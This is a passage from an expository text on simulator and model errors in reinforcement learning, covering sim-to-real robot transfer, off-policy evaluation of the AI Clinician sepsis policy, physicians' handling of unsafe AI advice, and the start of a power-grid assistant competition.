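| Noise in the simulator | Avoiding obstacles | Seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The marks are subjective and the groups are small, but individual failures show how the noise level mattered. In simulation without noise, one controller turned exactly 90 degrees at each wall and circled the arena indefinitely, earning a good score. The real robot never turned exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted out of the loop and hit things on the side where its network ignored the sensors.

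With double noise, evolution produced a controller that depended on the noise. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, neither of its two light sensors gave a strong enough signal to drive the wheels. In the simulator, random jumps occasionally raised both signals at once, which drove the robot forwards. The real robot jittered from side to side and at times backed into the rear wall. Too much randomness mainly made learning harder in Doom, but here it led the controller to rely on unrealistic noise.

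Jakobi and colleagues used the Khepera robot and note that, with its very accurate motors, it is probably much simpler to simulate than most. They expected their approach to become less practical as a robot's interactions with its surroundings grew more complex.

### Training over many simulator settings

A wrong mass or friction value stays wrong for the whole run, unlike noise, which changes from moment to moment. Domain randomization deals with these persistent errors. The developer chooses a range for each uncertain setting, such as mass, friction or the delay before a motor responds. Each simulated episode uses new values drawn from these ranges, and the developer trains one policy to do well on average across episodes.

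*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (Tobin et al., 2017) helped popularise the method, though it randomised the images and not the physics. Its network learned to locate objects from rendered scenes with deliberately unrealistic textures, then located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. The idea is older. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, traces it to the noise experiments of the 1990s and identifies varying the simulator's settings directly as the main change since then.

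Varying the simulated physics during training helped policies transfer to real machines in an experiment by Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), reported in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*. They used one laboratory machine that tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre and another that moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Each policy had 40 four-second trials on the first machine and 10 eight-second trials on the second. Policies trained with only the manufacturer's values solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. Policies trained over many settings transferred in most cases.

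All the policies had trained with simulated sensor noise, so noise alone was not enough here.

EPOpt, one of the methods in the comparison, tries to make a policy more robust by concentrating training on the settings where the policy does worst. In simulation, this improved performance under difficult conditions such as low friction but reduced it somewhat at the standard settings.

### Simulation optimization bias

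A developer can try only finitely many simulator settings, and the policy that scores best on them may do so partly because those settings happened to suit it. The average overestimate of performance, which Muratore and colleagues call the simulation optimization bias, is a form of the optimizer's curse.

Write J(π, ξ) for the return of policy π under setting ξ, and Ĵₙ(π) for its average over n randomly drawn settings. The bias is

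E[max Ĵₙ(π)] − max E[J(π, ξ)],

where both maxima run over all policies. The first term is the score that the training reports on average, and the second is the best score that any policy could achieve over the full range of settings.

As with the optimizer's curse, the bias cannot be negative, and it cannot grow as settings are added. An average over n + 1 settings equals the average of n + 1 smaller averages, each leaving out one setting. Choosing a separate policy for each smaller average would score at least as well as using one policy for all of them. The best score on n + 1 settings is therefore, on average, no higher than the best score on n.

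Suppose the ice on the pond is thick in half of the settings and thin in the other half. Crossing earns 10 on thick ice and 0 on thin ice, an average of 5, while the safe route always earns 6. The agent samples some settings and proposes the plan with the higher average in that sample, or the safe route if they tie.

| Settings sampled | Average forecast | Bias | Chance of proposing the crossing |
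|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 7.00 | 1.00 | 25% |
| 3 | 6.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 10 | 6.24 | 0.24 | 17% |
| 100 | 6.00 | less than 0.01 | 2% |

Each extra setting improves the forecast, but not every one improves the decision. With two settings, the crossing wins only if the ice is thick in both, while with three it wins if the ice is thick in at least two.

Nobody can calculate the bias directly for a real robot, so in their method, SPOTA, Muratore and colleagues estimate a related quantity and use it to decide when to stop training.

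1. It trains a candidate policy on a sample of settings.
2. It draws several fresh samples and trains a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate.
3. It compares the candidate with each reference policy on the settings where that reference policy trained.
4. From these differences it calculates an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on how much return the candidate gives up.
5. If the limit is above a threshold, it starts again with more settings.

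Most of the simulation is used for reference policies that will never run on a robot. Training one policy on all the settings would probably make it more robust, but the developer would have no estimate of how well it transfers.

### Physics that no setting contains

SPOTA's limit applies to a new setting drawn from the same range as the old ones, but reality may lie outside that range. Suppose a warm spring under the pond weakens the ice, so that it holds half the time. The simulator varies the thickness of the ice but has no spring, and its ice holds in 90% of settings. As the agent samples more settings, the bias shrinks towards zero and the forecast for the crossing settles at 9, although the crossing is still worth only 5.

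The same thing happens if the simulator does contain a spring but the developer gives it too narrow a range.

Theory supports domain randomization under a similar condition. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that the randomized policy's average loss per step, compared with the best policy for the real environment, shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer. The proof requires that the possible simulators be finite in number or vary smoothly, and that the real environment be one of them. If the simulator leaves out the spring, none of its settings matches the real robot, so the proof does not apply.

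### The transferability approach

In *The Transferability Approach*, Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013) got their information about missing physics from the robot itself. They hypothesized that performance in simulation conflicts with transfer to reality, because the fastest simulated behaviours often depend on effects that the engine models badly. If so, the controllers that rank highest in simulation are especially poor choices for the robot.

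They tested this search on a four-legged walking robot with eight motorised joints and on a small wheeled robot that had to navigate. The search gives every controller one score for performance in the simulator and another for disparity, which is how much its behaviour on the robot differs from its behaviour in the simulator. Measuring disparity takes a physical trial, and an evolutionary search considers far too many controllers to test them all. The search therefore estimates disparity with a surrogate, a learned predictor that is quicker to run than a trial.

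The search goes through these steps.

1. It runs a few controllers both in the simulator and on the robot, and measures the disparity of each.
2. It fits the surrogate to these measurements. The input is a short description of how the controller behaves in simulation, which costs nothing extra to obtain.
3. It evolves new controllers for high simulated performance and low predicted disparity at the same time.
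4. Now and then it tries one of the new controllers on the robot and adds the result to the surrogate's data.

For both robots, about ten physical trials were enough to find controllers that performed and transferred well. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, a short introduction to the method, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) describe it as making the search account for the simulator's limits. They also mapped performance across the whole range of control parameters for a simple four-legged robot, in simulation and in reality, to see where the two differ.

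Some invented numbers show how the two scores steer the choice.

| Gait | Simulated distance | Predicted disparity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 120 cm | 80 cm |
| B | 90 cm | 15 cm |
| C | 70 cm | 5 cm |
| D | 60 cm | 20 cm |

An ordinary search proposes gait A. The two-score search discards only gait D, because B and C both go further with less disparity. It keeps A, B and C because each is better than each of the other two on at least one score. An engineer can then see that A goes 30 cm further than B but has 65 cm more disparity.

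This resembles the penalty in MOPO, but the engineer doesn't have to fix a penalty weight in advance, and the warning comes from measured failures of the simulator.

Ten trials cover very little of what a walking robot can do, so the surrogate's prediction for a gait unlike those tested is a guess. A search for low predicted disparity can also favour gaits whose disparity the surrogate underestimates, just as a search for high return favours inflated returns. Testing some of the controllers the search currently prefers is a good defence, because it collects new data where such errors would do harm. WoVR's second round of recordings worked in much the same way.

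Searching on hardware instead of in a simulator can still produce a design that works only under the conditions of the search, as in one case from Lehman and colleagues' collection. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real reconfigurable chip to tell two signal frequencies apart. After 5,000 generations it worked perfectly, but only at the temperature of the laboratory, and it depended on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip.

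### Learning where a model can be trusted

A whole gait gets one disparity score, but a simulator may predict some parts of a long plan well and others badly. For example, a rope's motion through open air is fairly easy to predict, but once the rope drags over an edge, its motion depends on friction and stiffness, which are hard to measure and often vary along its length.

*Learning When to Trust a Dynamics Model for Planning in Reduced State Spaces* (2020) plans how a robot moves a rope using a crude model that replaces the rope with a virtual elastic band between the robot's two grippers. A neural network, trained on examples of where the band does and does not behave like the rope, classifies each move as reliable or unreliable. Although the network was trained on one rope in one setting with a simple hook, it also improved planning for ropes of other lengths and in more complex surroundings.

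But when used as a strict rule, it could reject every move from some starting positions, which left the planner with no plan. Even a milder version could leave only a narrow way through and make planning slower.

*Learning where to trust unreliable models in an unstructured world* (Mitrano, McConachie and Berenson, 2021) addresses the problem of a planner getting stuck. The robot first learns a model of how a rope moves when nothing is in the way, then collects a limited set of examples in which the rope meets obstacles. A move counts as reliable if the predicted result is within a set distance of the actual one, and a classifier learns to distinguish reliable moves from unreliable ones. The planner prefers moves that the classifier accepts. If the rope is already somewhere the model can't be trusted, a separate recovery policy chooses actions likely to return it to where the model is reliable.

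The alternative of using the obstacle examples to improve the rope model itself worked poorly. There were too few examples to teach the robot how a rope behaves in contact, though enough to teach it where its predictions fail. The full method did significantly better than trusting the learned model everywhere, and Mitrano and colleagues also tried it on physical mock-ups of household and car-assembly tasks, with a two-armed robot handling an automotive hose.

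The gain depends on whether the robot can complete the task while staying in situations where its model is reliable. *Helping robots learn what they can and can't do in new situations*, the University of Michigan's account of the work, explains that the robot can move a charging cord into place but needs another method to plug it into the phone. Plugging it in involves contact throughout, so there is no reliable way to do it with this method. The account adds that a robot collecting its own examples needs safety limits while it explores.

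A planner with several models can use the same information to choose between them. In *Learning model preconditions for planning with multiple models* (2021), a network predicts the size of each model's error, and the planner uses the fastest model that is accurate enough for each move. The tests had a real robot place a rod in a box and in a closed drawer. *Planning with learned model preconditions for water manipulation* applies the idea to pouring and carrying water.

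All these classifiers can catch an error that every model in an ensemble shares, as the surprise signal in the previous section can, but they need recorded examples of similar errors.

### Correcting the simulator with a little real data

*Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (Lanier et al., 2025) presents ReDRAW, a system that trains a world model in simulation, freezes it, and then learns a small correction to its predictions from real recordings. This keeps most of what the model learned in simulation and corrects the part most likely to be wrong. The correction applies to the model's compressed internal state because correcting whole camera images would be impractical. The policy then trains on imagined rollouts with the corrected dynamics. Lanier and colleagues tested ReDRAW on simulated control tasks with altered physics and on a real robot that follows a lane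 by camera. With few recordings, the small correction avoided the overfitting that harmed more conventional ways of adapting the model.

SimDist, the system in *Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026), trains a world model in a physics engine to do four things: summarise camera images and other observations, estimate how good each state is in the long run, predict the reward for each step, and predict what each action leads to. On the real robot, it freezes the parts that do the first three and retrains only the last.

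Their reason is that the first three depend less on exact physics. For a robot inserting a peg in a hole, a state with the peg half in is better than one with the peg beside the hole, whatever the friction. The estimates don't have to be accurate as long as they rank real states correctly. The effect of a particular push does depend on friction, but ordinary prediction errors on real recordings are enough to correct the predicted effect.

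Levy and colleagues also expect the planner to exploit the model wherever its training data are sparse. They therefore add random actions and stretches of behaviour from half-trained policies to some of the simulated demonstrations, so that the training data include mistakes and recoveries as well as successes.

With 15 to 30 minutes of real data, SimDist improved on all four tasks. Two were assembly tasks for a robot arm, and the other two required a four-legged robot to walk on a slippery slope and on foam. Competing methods that fine-tuned a whole policy made little progress or got worse.

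An error could also survive in the frozen parts. If training in simulation assigned a high value to a state that is dangerous in reality, retraining the dynamics model would only help the robot reach that state more reliably.

### Wrong physics and good controllers

SimDist supports a view held by many roboticists, that a simulator should be judged more by how much performance a controller loses on the robot than by how accurate its physics is. That loss can be small even when the simulator is plainly wrong. Tobin and colleagues used textures that looked like nothing in the real world. Jakobi and colleagues' simulator ignored the height of objects, updated only ten times a second and treated all sensors of the same type as identical. Even so, one of its light-seeking controllers behaved so similarly in simulation and on the robot that they could see no difference.

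A wrong simulator can even help after the robot has changed. Lehman and colleagues describe a six-legged robot whose developers evolved a large and varied collection of gaits in simulation. When a leg broke, the simulated speeds no longer applied. The robot tested a few gaits from the collection on the real floor and was walking again in under two minutes.

That robot measured each gait before relying on it. Feedback during the motion can also correct some errors. The policies that Muratore and colleagues trained on a single setting could adjust the motion 500 times a second, but nearly all of their trials failed.

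None of this makes the simulator's forecasts more reliable. A simulator that ranks gaits correctly but doubles every distance will still identify the right gait, but it will predict that the robot can cross a 10-metre gap between charging stations when the battery will last for only 5 metres.

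## The AI Clinician and its sepsis treatment recommendations

In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London and their American partners presented the AI Clinician, which used hospital records to recommend drug doses for sepsis, a severe infection that makes organs fail. An engineer can test a doubtful gait on a real robot, but a hospital can't give a patient a doubtful dose just to check a simulator, so the developers relied on the records to estimate how well the advice would work. They estimated that patients would do considerably better on it than they had under their own doctors. Much of the later dispute was about whether the records could support that estimate.

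Doctors treat the low blood pressure of sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little of either can deprive the organs of blood, and too much can also do serious harm. Nobody knows the best doses for an individual patient, so doctors' choices vary widely, which gives an algorithm different treatments to compare.

### A simulated intensive care unit

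The developers built their simulator in six steps.

1. They took 17,083 intensive care admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of records from a Boston teaching hospital, and used 80% of them for training. For every four hours of a patient's stay, they summarised 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.
2. A clustering algorithm sorted these summaries into 750 groups of similar ones. Each group became a patient state. Two more states stand for discharge and death.
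3. They divided the doses of each drug into five levels, from none to very high, which gives 25 combinations.
4. For each state and combination, they counted how often patients moved to each other state in the next four hours. These frequencies became the simulator's transition probabilities. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
5. They set a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.99.
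6. They solved the simulator by policy iteration. This method calculates the expected return of a policy in every state, switches each state to the action with the highest expected return, and repeats until nothing changes.

Policy iteration finds the exact optimum in a simulator this small, whereas the planners in earlier sections could miss a better plan. Any bad advice must therefore come from the states, the transition estimates or the reward.

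### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one policy would perform, using data gathered under another. The developers did this with importance sampling, which relies on real patients' outcomes and gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. Scoring the new policy in the simulator would have repeated the simulator's errors.

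Suppose 100 patients are in the same state. Their doctors give a vasopressor to 20 of them, and 78 of the 100 survive. The new policy would give the drug 80% of the time. Each patient's weight is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment they received, divided by the probability that the doctors would choose it.

| Treatment received | Patients | Survivors | Weight per patient |
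|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor | 20 | 18 | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 |
| No vasopressor | 80 | 60 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 |

The weighted number of survivors is 4 × 18 + 0.25 × 60 = 87, and the weights add up to 100, so the estimated survival rate is 87%. This estimate is less certain than one from 100 equally weighted patients, because 20 patients carry most of the weight. The effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is only about 31.

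The estimate also assumes that the recorded state includes every factor that influenced the doctors' choices and also affects survival. If the 20 treated patients reached hospital sooner and the records omit this, the estimate wrongly counts the benefit of arriving sooner as an effect of the drug.

A patient's weight is the product of the weights for each treatment decision in intensive care. The AI Clinician recommends a single combination in each state, so one disagreement with the doctors would reduce a patient's weight to zero. To avoid this, the developers scored a softened version of the policy, which chooses the recommended combination 99% of the time and splits the remaining 1% among the other 24. One disagreement still makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would, if the doctors were equally likely to choose either combination. If doctors agreed with the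 policy on a random half of their decisions, only one in 16,384 patients with 14 decisions would match it on all of them.

The developers built 500 versions of the simulator from different groupings of the data and kept the policy whose score had the highest lower confidence limit on the held-back 20% of patients. Because that limit is a noisy estimate, the winning policy's score may be high partly by luck, a problem called the optimizer's curse. To guard against this, they then scored the policy on 79,073 admissions from a separate database covering 128 other intensive care units. The policy scored 84.5 there and the doctors 56.9. Without discounting, these scores would correspond to mortality of about 8% and 22%. But a second database can't correct an error that both databases share, such as failing to record a reason doctors chose a treatment.

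Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses came closest to the recommended doses. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a stable patient who needs no vasopressor and receives none has been treated exactly as recommended, and would probably have survived anyway.

### The policy that gives no drugs

For comparison, the developers had also scored a policy that never gives either drug, and it outscored the doctors in most of the 500 versions. In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) took this as a sign that the simulator or the evaluation was faulty, since it is hard to believe that leaving every sepsis patient untreated would save lives.

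The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They explain that importance sampling scores the zero-drug policy using only patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. Suppose 60 of 100 patients are mildly ill and receive no drugs, and 57 of them survive. The other 40 are seriously ill and all receive drugs, and 24 of them survive. The doctors' survival rate is 81%. The zero-drug policy scores 95% because only the 60 mild cases count, although it would leave the 40 serious ones untreated.

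Komorowski and colleagues deny that the AI policy also owes its score to untreated patients. A policy that did would mostly recommend no drugs, but the AI policy recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave.

This explains the zero-drug score, but it also confirms that the method can score a policy on patients unlike those it would treat. The AI policy's higher average dose rules out the most extreme version of this problem, but not a milder one. Jeter and colleagues argue that the policy is not penalised for deaths in difficult cases when it recommends something different from what the doctors did. Komorowski and colleagues reply that such cases reveal little, whether the doctors or the policy were right. That is true of a policy chosen in advance, but the developers chose theirs from 500 because it scored well. Choosing this way favours policies that happen to differ from the doctors in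 cases that ended badly.

### Untreated low blood pressure

To see what such a policy recommends, Jeter and colleagues built their own version from 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had received both drugs, using one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones. Their best policy had an estimated return of 40, which they translate into a mortality of about 30%, compared with 40% under the doctors. Yet it recommended no treatment for one patient for hours while their blood pressure was below the usual target of 65 mm Hg.

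Komorowski and colleagues object that this came from a different model, trained on a small and unusual group of patients, and that a single case proves nothing. They also point out that the patient's doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, so the records may omit a reason for holding back. These objections are fair, but they don't show what the AI Clinician itself would have recommended.

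Festor, Jia and colleagues, who included several of the AI Clinician's developers, provided better evidence three years later in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022). They defined four hazardous decisions and counted them in MIMIC-III.

| Situation | Hazardous decision | Decision points | Doctors made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
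| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 3% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of low blood volume | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | Maximum fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

The AI Clinician made fewer hazardous recommendations than the doctors in three of the four situations. The difference in the third row of the table was not statistically significant. Across all 984,269 decision points, the doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions and the AI Clinician made 20,079 hazardous recommendations, only about 7% fewer. The system therefore does not seem to have been less safe than the doctors, but it had not learned to avoid obvious dangers either.

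Some of the doctors' choices may have been sensible. Doctors who left low blood pressure untreated tended to do so in patients who were otherwise relatively well, and they may have had other reasons that the records omit.

Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, a figure they chose by trial and error. The number of hazardous recommendations fell to 18,929. The new policy recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, perhaps because it was treating low blood pressure that the old one had left untreated. The penalty changes the reward but not the transition estimates, so it helps only with dangers that someone has thought to list.

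The estimated returns in this assessment are hard to believe. The original policy scored 99.5, the retrained one 90 and the doctors 0. If the scale still ran from −100 to 100, a return of 99.5 would mean that at least 399 of every 400 patients survive, and a return of 0 would mean that about half of the doctors' patients died. In the records, roughly four in five patients survived. The comparison between policies might still be right, but the returns are not reliable survival forecasts.

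### Rare treatments and matching mortality

Komorowski and colleagues defend the system's safety partly on the grounds that it could recommend only treatments that doctors had used fairly often. Doctors had chosen the recommended combination more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and 5% of the time or less in the other 237, almost a third.

Even 5% can mean few patients. At about 14 decisions per patient, an average state contains roughly 260 decisions, and 5% of those is 13. Suppose ten dose combinations all lead to a survival rate of 80%, and 13 patients have received each. On average, the combination with the best record will show a survival rate of about 95% by chance alone. Barring the rarest treatments therefore keeps the policy away from doses that nobody uses, but the policy can still favor doses that only did well by chance.

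Jeter and colleagues also asked for evidence that the transition estimates fit the data. Komorowski and colleagues responded by simulating 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. The simulated patients had a mortality of 22.47% and an average stay of 14.51 steps, compared with 22.5% and 14.42 steps in the records.

A table of counted frequencies is almost certain to pass this test on the records it came from. In those records, as many patients enter each state as leave it, and a simulation that uses the same starting states, treatments and frequencies preserves that balance. The simulated average mortality therefore matches the recorded average even if the 750 states group patients badly.

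A simulator can match the recorded survival rate under the doctors' choices and still be wrong about a different policy. In a made-up example, doctors treating patients in one state give dose A to 95 patients, of whom 76 survive, and dose B to 5 patients, who all survive by luck. The true survival rate with dose B is 60%. Simulating the doctors' choices gives a survival rate of 81%, exactly as recorded. A planner in the same simulator gives everyone dose B and predicts that all will survive, but only 60% do. Because the doctors seldom used dose B, the error in its estimated survival rate barely affected the average until the planner recommended it to everyone.

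### Four-hour steps

Jeter and colleagues also criticise the four-hour steps. A vasopressor acts almost at once, so within four hours a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can give the drug and the pressure can recover. The summary of that period may then show a normal pressure and a dose of vasopressor, which could teach the system to give the drug to patients whose pressure is normal.

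Komorowski and colleagues accept that four-hour time steps are coarse and call them a first compromise with the available data. Jeter and colleagues had also criticised the decision to reward only survival, because it ignores blood pressure during treatment. Komorowski and colleagues defend that decision by arguing that trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, and that treatments can improve such short-term measures but worsen survival.

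Later work supports shorter steps. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) compared several step sizes and got the best overall results with one-hour and two-hour steps, though it too relied on off-policy evaluation.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) could compare forecasts with outcomes in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* because they used virtual patients. They took an established simulator for insulin dosing in diabetes, which US regulators accept in place of animal studies, and changed it so that decisions came at irregular intervals. They then recorded a competent agent treating 30 virtual patients and trained new agents on the recordings, some with the original timings and others with data averaged over fixed intervals.

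The two methods that try to improve on the recorded treatment did so with the original timings, but with four-hour intervals every agent did worse than the treatment it had learned from. Off-policy evaluation did not detect this. Frost and colleagues used fitted Q evaluation, which trains a network to predict a policy's return from the log instead of reweighting patients. On the averaged data, it predicted that agents that at best matched the recorded treatment would achieve 1.5 to 3 times its return. The evaluation used the same distorted data as the training, so it reproduced the same error. Its predictions were reasonably accurate on the original timings.

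Averaging can reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. Researchers often pair each treatment with measurements from the previous interval, so that the measurements treated as its cause don't include its effects. If a doctor raises insulin because glucose has just spiked, the spike then appears after the insulin in the data. Frost and colleagues found this reversal in more than 70% of such pairs in real intensive care records.

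Their virtual decisions came at random times, whereas doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse, so the effect in a hospital may differ in size. They also tested only agents that learn without a world model. Still, forecasts of this kind are often the only evidence available. Of the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed, 43 used resampled data, 45 relied entirely on retrospective evaluation, and only three included a prospective trial on people.

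### Leaving some patients to the doctors

A planner can also leave the decision to doctors where its simulator is weak. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2018), Raghu, Komorowski and Singh tried this with a neural network in place of the 750 states. The network used a patient's last few measurements and treatments to predict how the measurements would change over the next four hours. It could sometimes follow the overall course of an illness, but its predictions got worse over longer rollouts.

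Raghu and colleagues started with a policy that copied the doctors' behaviour, then improved it through small updates on simulated ten-step rollouts. The simulator was less accurate for patients with very mild organ failure, whose data contain little signal, and for those with very severe organ failure, whose condition changes unpredictably. They therefore tested policies that follow the doctors at some levels of severity and the learned policy at others.

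They scored each combination in three ways, using a form of importance sampling, a fitted model of returns, and doubly robust estimation, which combines importance sampling with the fitted model. The returns include rewards for improvement along the way as well as for survival.

| Mild | Medium | Severe | Importance sampling | Doubly robust | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Learned | Learned | 10.8 | 11.5 | 9.33 |
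| Learned | Learned | Doctors | 11.7 | 11.8 | 9.35 |
| Doctors | Learned | Doctors | 12.1 | 12.8 | 9.35 |
| Learned | Doctors | Learned | 7.63 | 7.58 | 9.34 |
| Doctors | Doctors | Doctors | 10.2 | 9.87 | 9.36 |

Leaving both the mild and the severe cases to doctors raised the estimated return by 1.3 on each of the first two measures. The worst combination used the learned policy only where the simulator was weak. This pattern fits the idea that the planner's advice is most useful where its predictions are most accurate. Doctors may also follow well-tried protocols for the mildest and most severe cases, which would leave less to improve.

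The fitted model gave all five policies nearly the same score, so its scores offered no reason to prefer one over another. The doctors' actual average return was 9.90, close to the doubly robust estimate for their policy, but nobody can check the estimates for the other four policies this way. Raghu and colleagues give no margins of error for the table.

Deferral hands the patient to a doctor who can examine them, whereas the offline planners' uncertainty penalties steer the plan towards familiar states. Deferral works only if the developers know where the simulator is weak and the doctors do better there.

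Researchers now build far more ambitious simulators of patients. *Medical world models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that use data such as scans, health records and brain recordings to predict how a patient's condition would change under different treatments. Many cover only part of the task, such as summarising a patient's condition or predicting its course without comparing treatments. Liu and colleagues warn that long rollouts can become unreliable, and that a model can generate a realistic scan without having learned the effect of a treatment.

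### Two audits from 2026

Better simulators do not make evaluation easier. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, scored several policies, including one in the style of the AI Clinician, on 500 MIMIC-III patients. Returns could range from −1 for death to 1 for survival.

| Policy | Doubly robust | Fitted Q evaluation |
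|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.667 | 0.567 |
| AI Clinician style | −0.517 | 0.646 |
| Random doses | −1.498 | 0.395 |

The AI Clinician's approach scores far below the doctors under one method and above them under the other. The doubly robust score for random doses is lower than any real policy could get. Pei and colleagues report that the effective sample size was low for every policy that differed from the doctors' behaviour, so a few patients can dominate an estimate. The 95% interval for the AI-Clinician-style policy ran from −0.695 to 1.105, which covers most of the possible range.

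Their own method limits the search to eight treatments proposed by a language model trained to imitate doctors. A separate network picks the one with the highest estimated return, favoring treatments on which its two estimates roughly agree. This policy beat the doctors on both measures, by 0.214 on the doubly robust one. At a second hospital, the estimated gain was only 0.058, with an interval that included zero.

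When the network instead chose freely among all 25 dose combinations, its fitted Q score was similar, but its choices were much harder to check. Pei and colleagues capped the weight ratio at each decision to stop a few patients from dominating the estimate. The cap applied to 47–48% of ratios when the network chose among eight proposals and to 91.8% when it chose freely. The wider search thus led to treatments for which the records provided less evidence.

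A policy can also score well and still respond dangerously to a change in the patient's condition. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, audited two policies by altering only the lactate values in the records and watching how the recommended doses changed. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, and guidelines call for more intensive treatment as it rises.

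The policy with the better standard scores reduced treatment by about 15% at moderate to high lactate levels. The other policy, which Ren and Liao designed to avoid this fault, increased treatment steadily by about 10%. The faulty policy scored slightly higher on fitted Q evaluation, at 65.29 against 63.43.

Ren and Liao attribute the fault to end-of-life care. Doctors often stop vasopressors when a dying patient moves to comfort care, and lactate tends to be very high at that point. The records do not label these decisions, so a model can wrongly learn them as a treatment rule. This explanation is plausible but unproved, since nobody can confirm which decisions were palliative without labels. The audit changes lactate while leaving other measurements unchanged, which may produce combinations of values that no real patient could have.

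The faulty policy imitates doctors and does not plan in a simulator, so this is not model exploitation. But a simulator built from the same records could learn the same false link. The AI Clinician's developers tried to prevent this by excluding patients whose vasopressors had stopped shortly before they died.

### What doctors did with unsafe advice

In 2019, the AI Clinician's developers described it as nowhere near ready for clinical use. They intended a finished version to advise a doctor, who could refuse its recommendations, rather than treat patients by itself. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this safeguard works.

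Thirty-eight intensive care physicians each treated six simulated patients, for a total of 228 trials. The room contained a mannequin, a monitor with vital signs, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, the physicians chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw a recommendation on a screen and could then change their doses. They also had to decide whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically. Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were unsafe.

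The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, so about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead. If requests for a senior colleague's opinion also count as catching the error, the physicians caught 92% of the unsafe recommendations. In half of the unsafe trials, the nurse then tried to persuade the physicians to accept the recommendation, and two junior physicians who had stopped it agreed to let it through.

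Doctors who readily reject advice will also reject some good advice. If one recommendation in 20 were unsafe and the same rates applied, then out of every 1,000 recommendations doctors would stop about 42 of the 50 unsafe ones and about 275 of the 950 safe ones. Some of those safe recommendations could be unusual because they are better than current practice, and finding such treatments is the reason for building the system.

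The unsafe advice was also easy to spot. Festor and colleagues wrote the recommendations themselves, and the unsafe ones involved extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. They acknowledge that this may overstate how often physicians would stop unsafe advice. A planner that exploits a small error in a table of transitions is more likely to recommend a dose that looks reasonable, and nobody has tested whether physicians would catch such a dose. The physicians also had no time pressure and knew that the system had never been through a prospective trial, which may have made them more careful than they would be on a busy ward.

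Explanations appeared beside each recommendation. Some showed how far the recommended dose's estimated return exceeded that of the alternatives, or the dose's predicted effect on the risk of death. The researchers invented these too, but real systems can produce them from their own value estimates. An error that inflates a dose's estimated return then also makes the explanation for that dose look stronger.

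The physicians do not seem to have relied on the explanations to detect unsafe advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where 19 of them looked. They looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, but almost all of the difference came from looks at the recommendation itself. They looked at each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small group. How useful they said an explanation was did not correlate with how much they looked at it.

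The physicians did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient any more after unsafe advice than after safe advice, although all three were sources of evidence from outside the system. The screen showed both kinds of advice in the same way, without the kind of warning that some power-grid assistants give their operators.

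## Power-grid assistants that warn the operator about their own advice

Unlike the screen in the sepsis experiment, an assistant can warn its user when its own advice is doubtful. In 2021 RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, and several research partners held a competition to test this idea. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the competition.

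The competition attracted 100 participants, whose agents ran a simulated grid through 24 one-week scenarios in five-minute steps. Each power line can carry only so much current without overheating. A line that stays overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnects automatically, and its current moves to other lines, which may then overload too. The scenario ends in a blackout as soon as some demand goes unmet.

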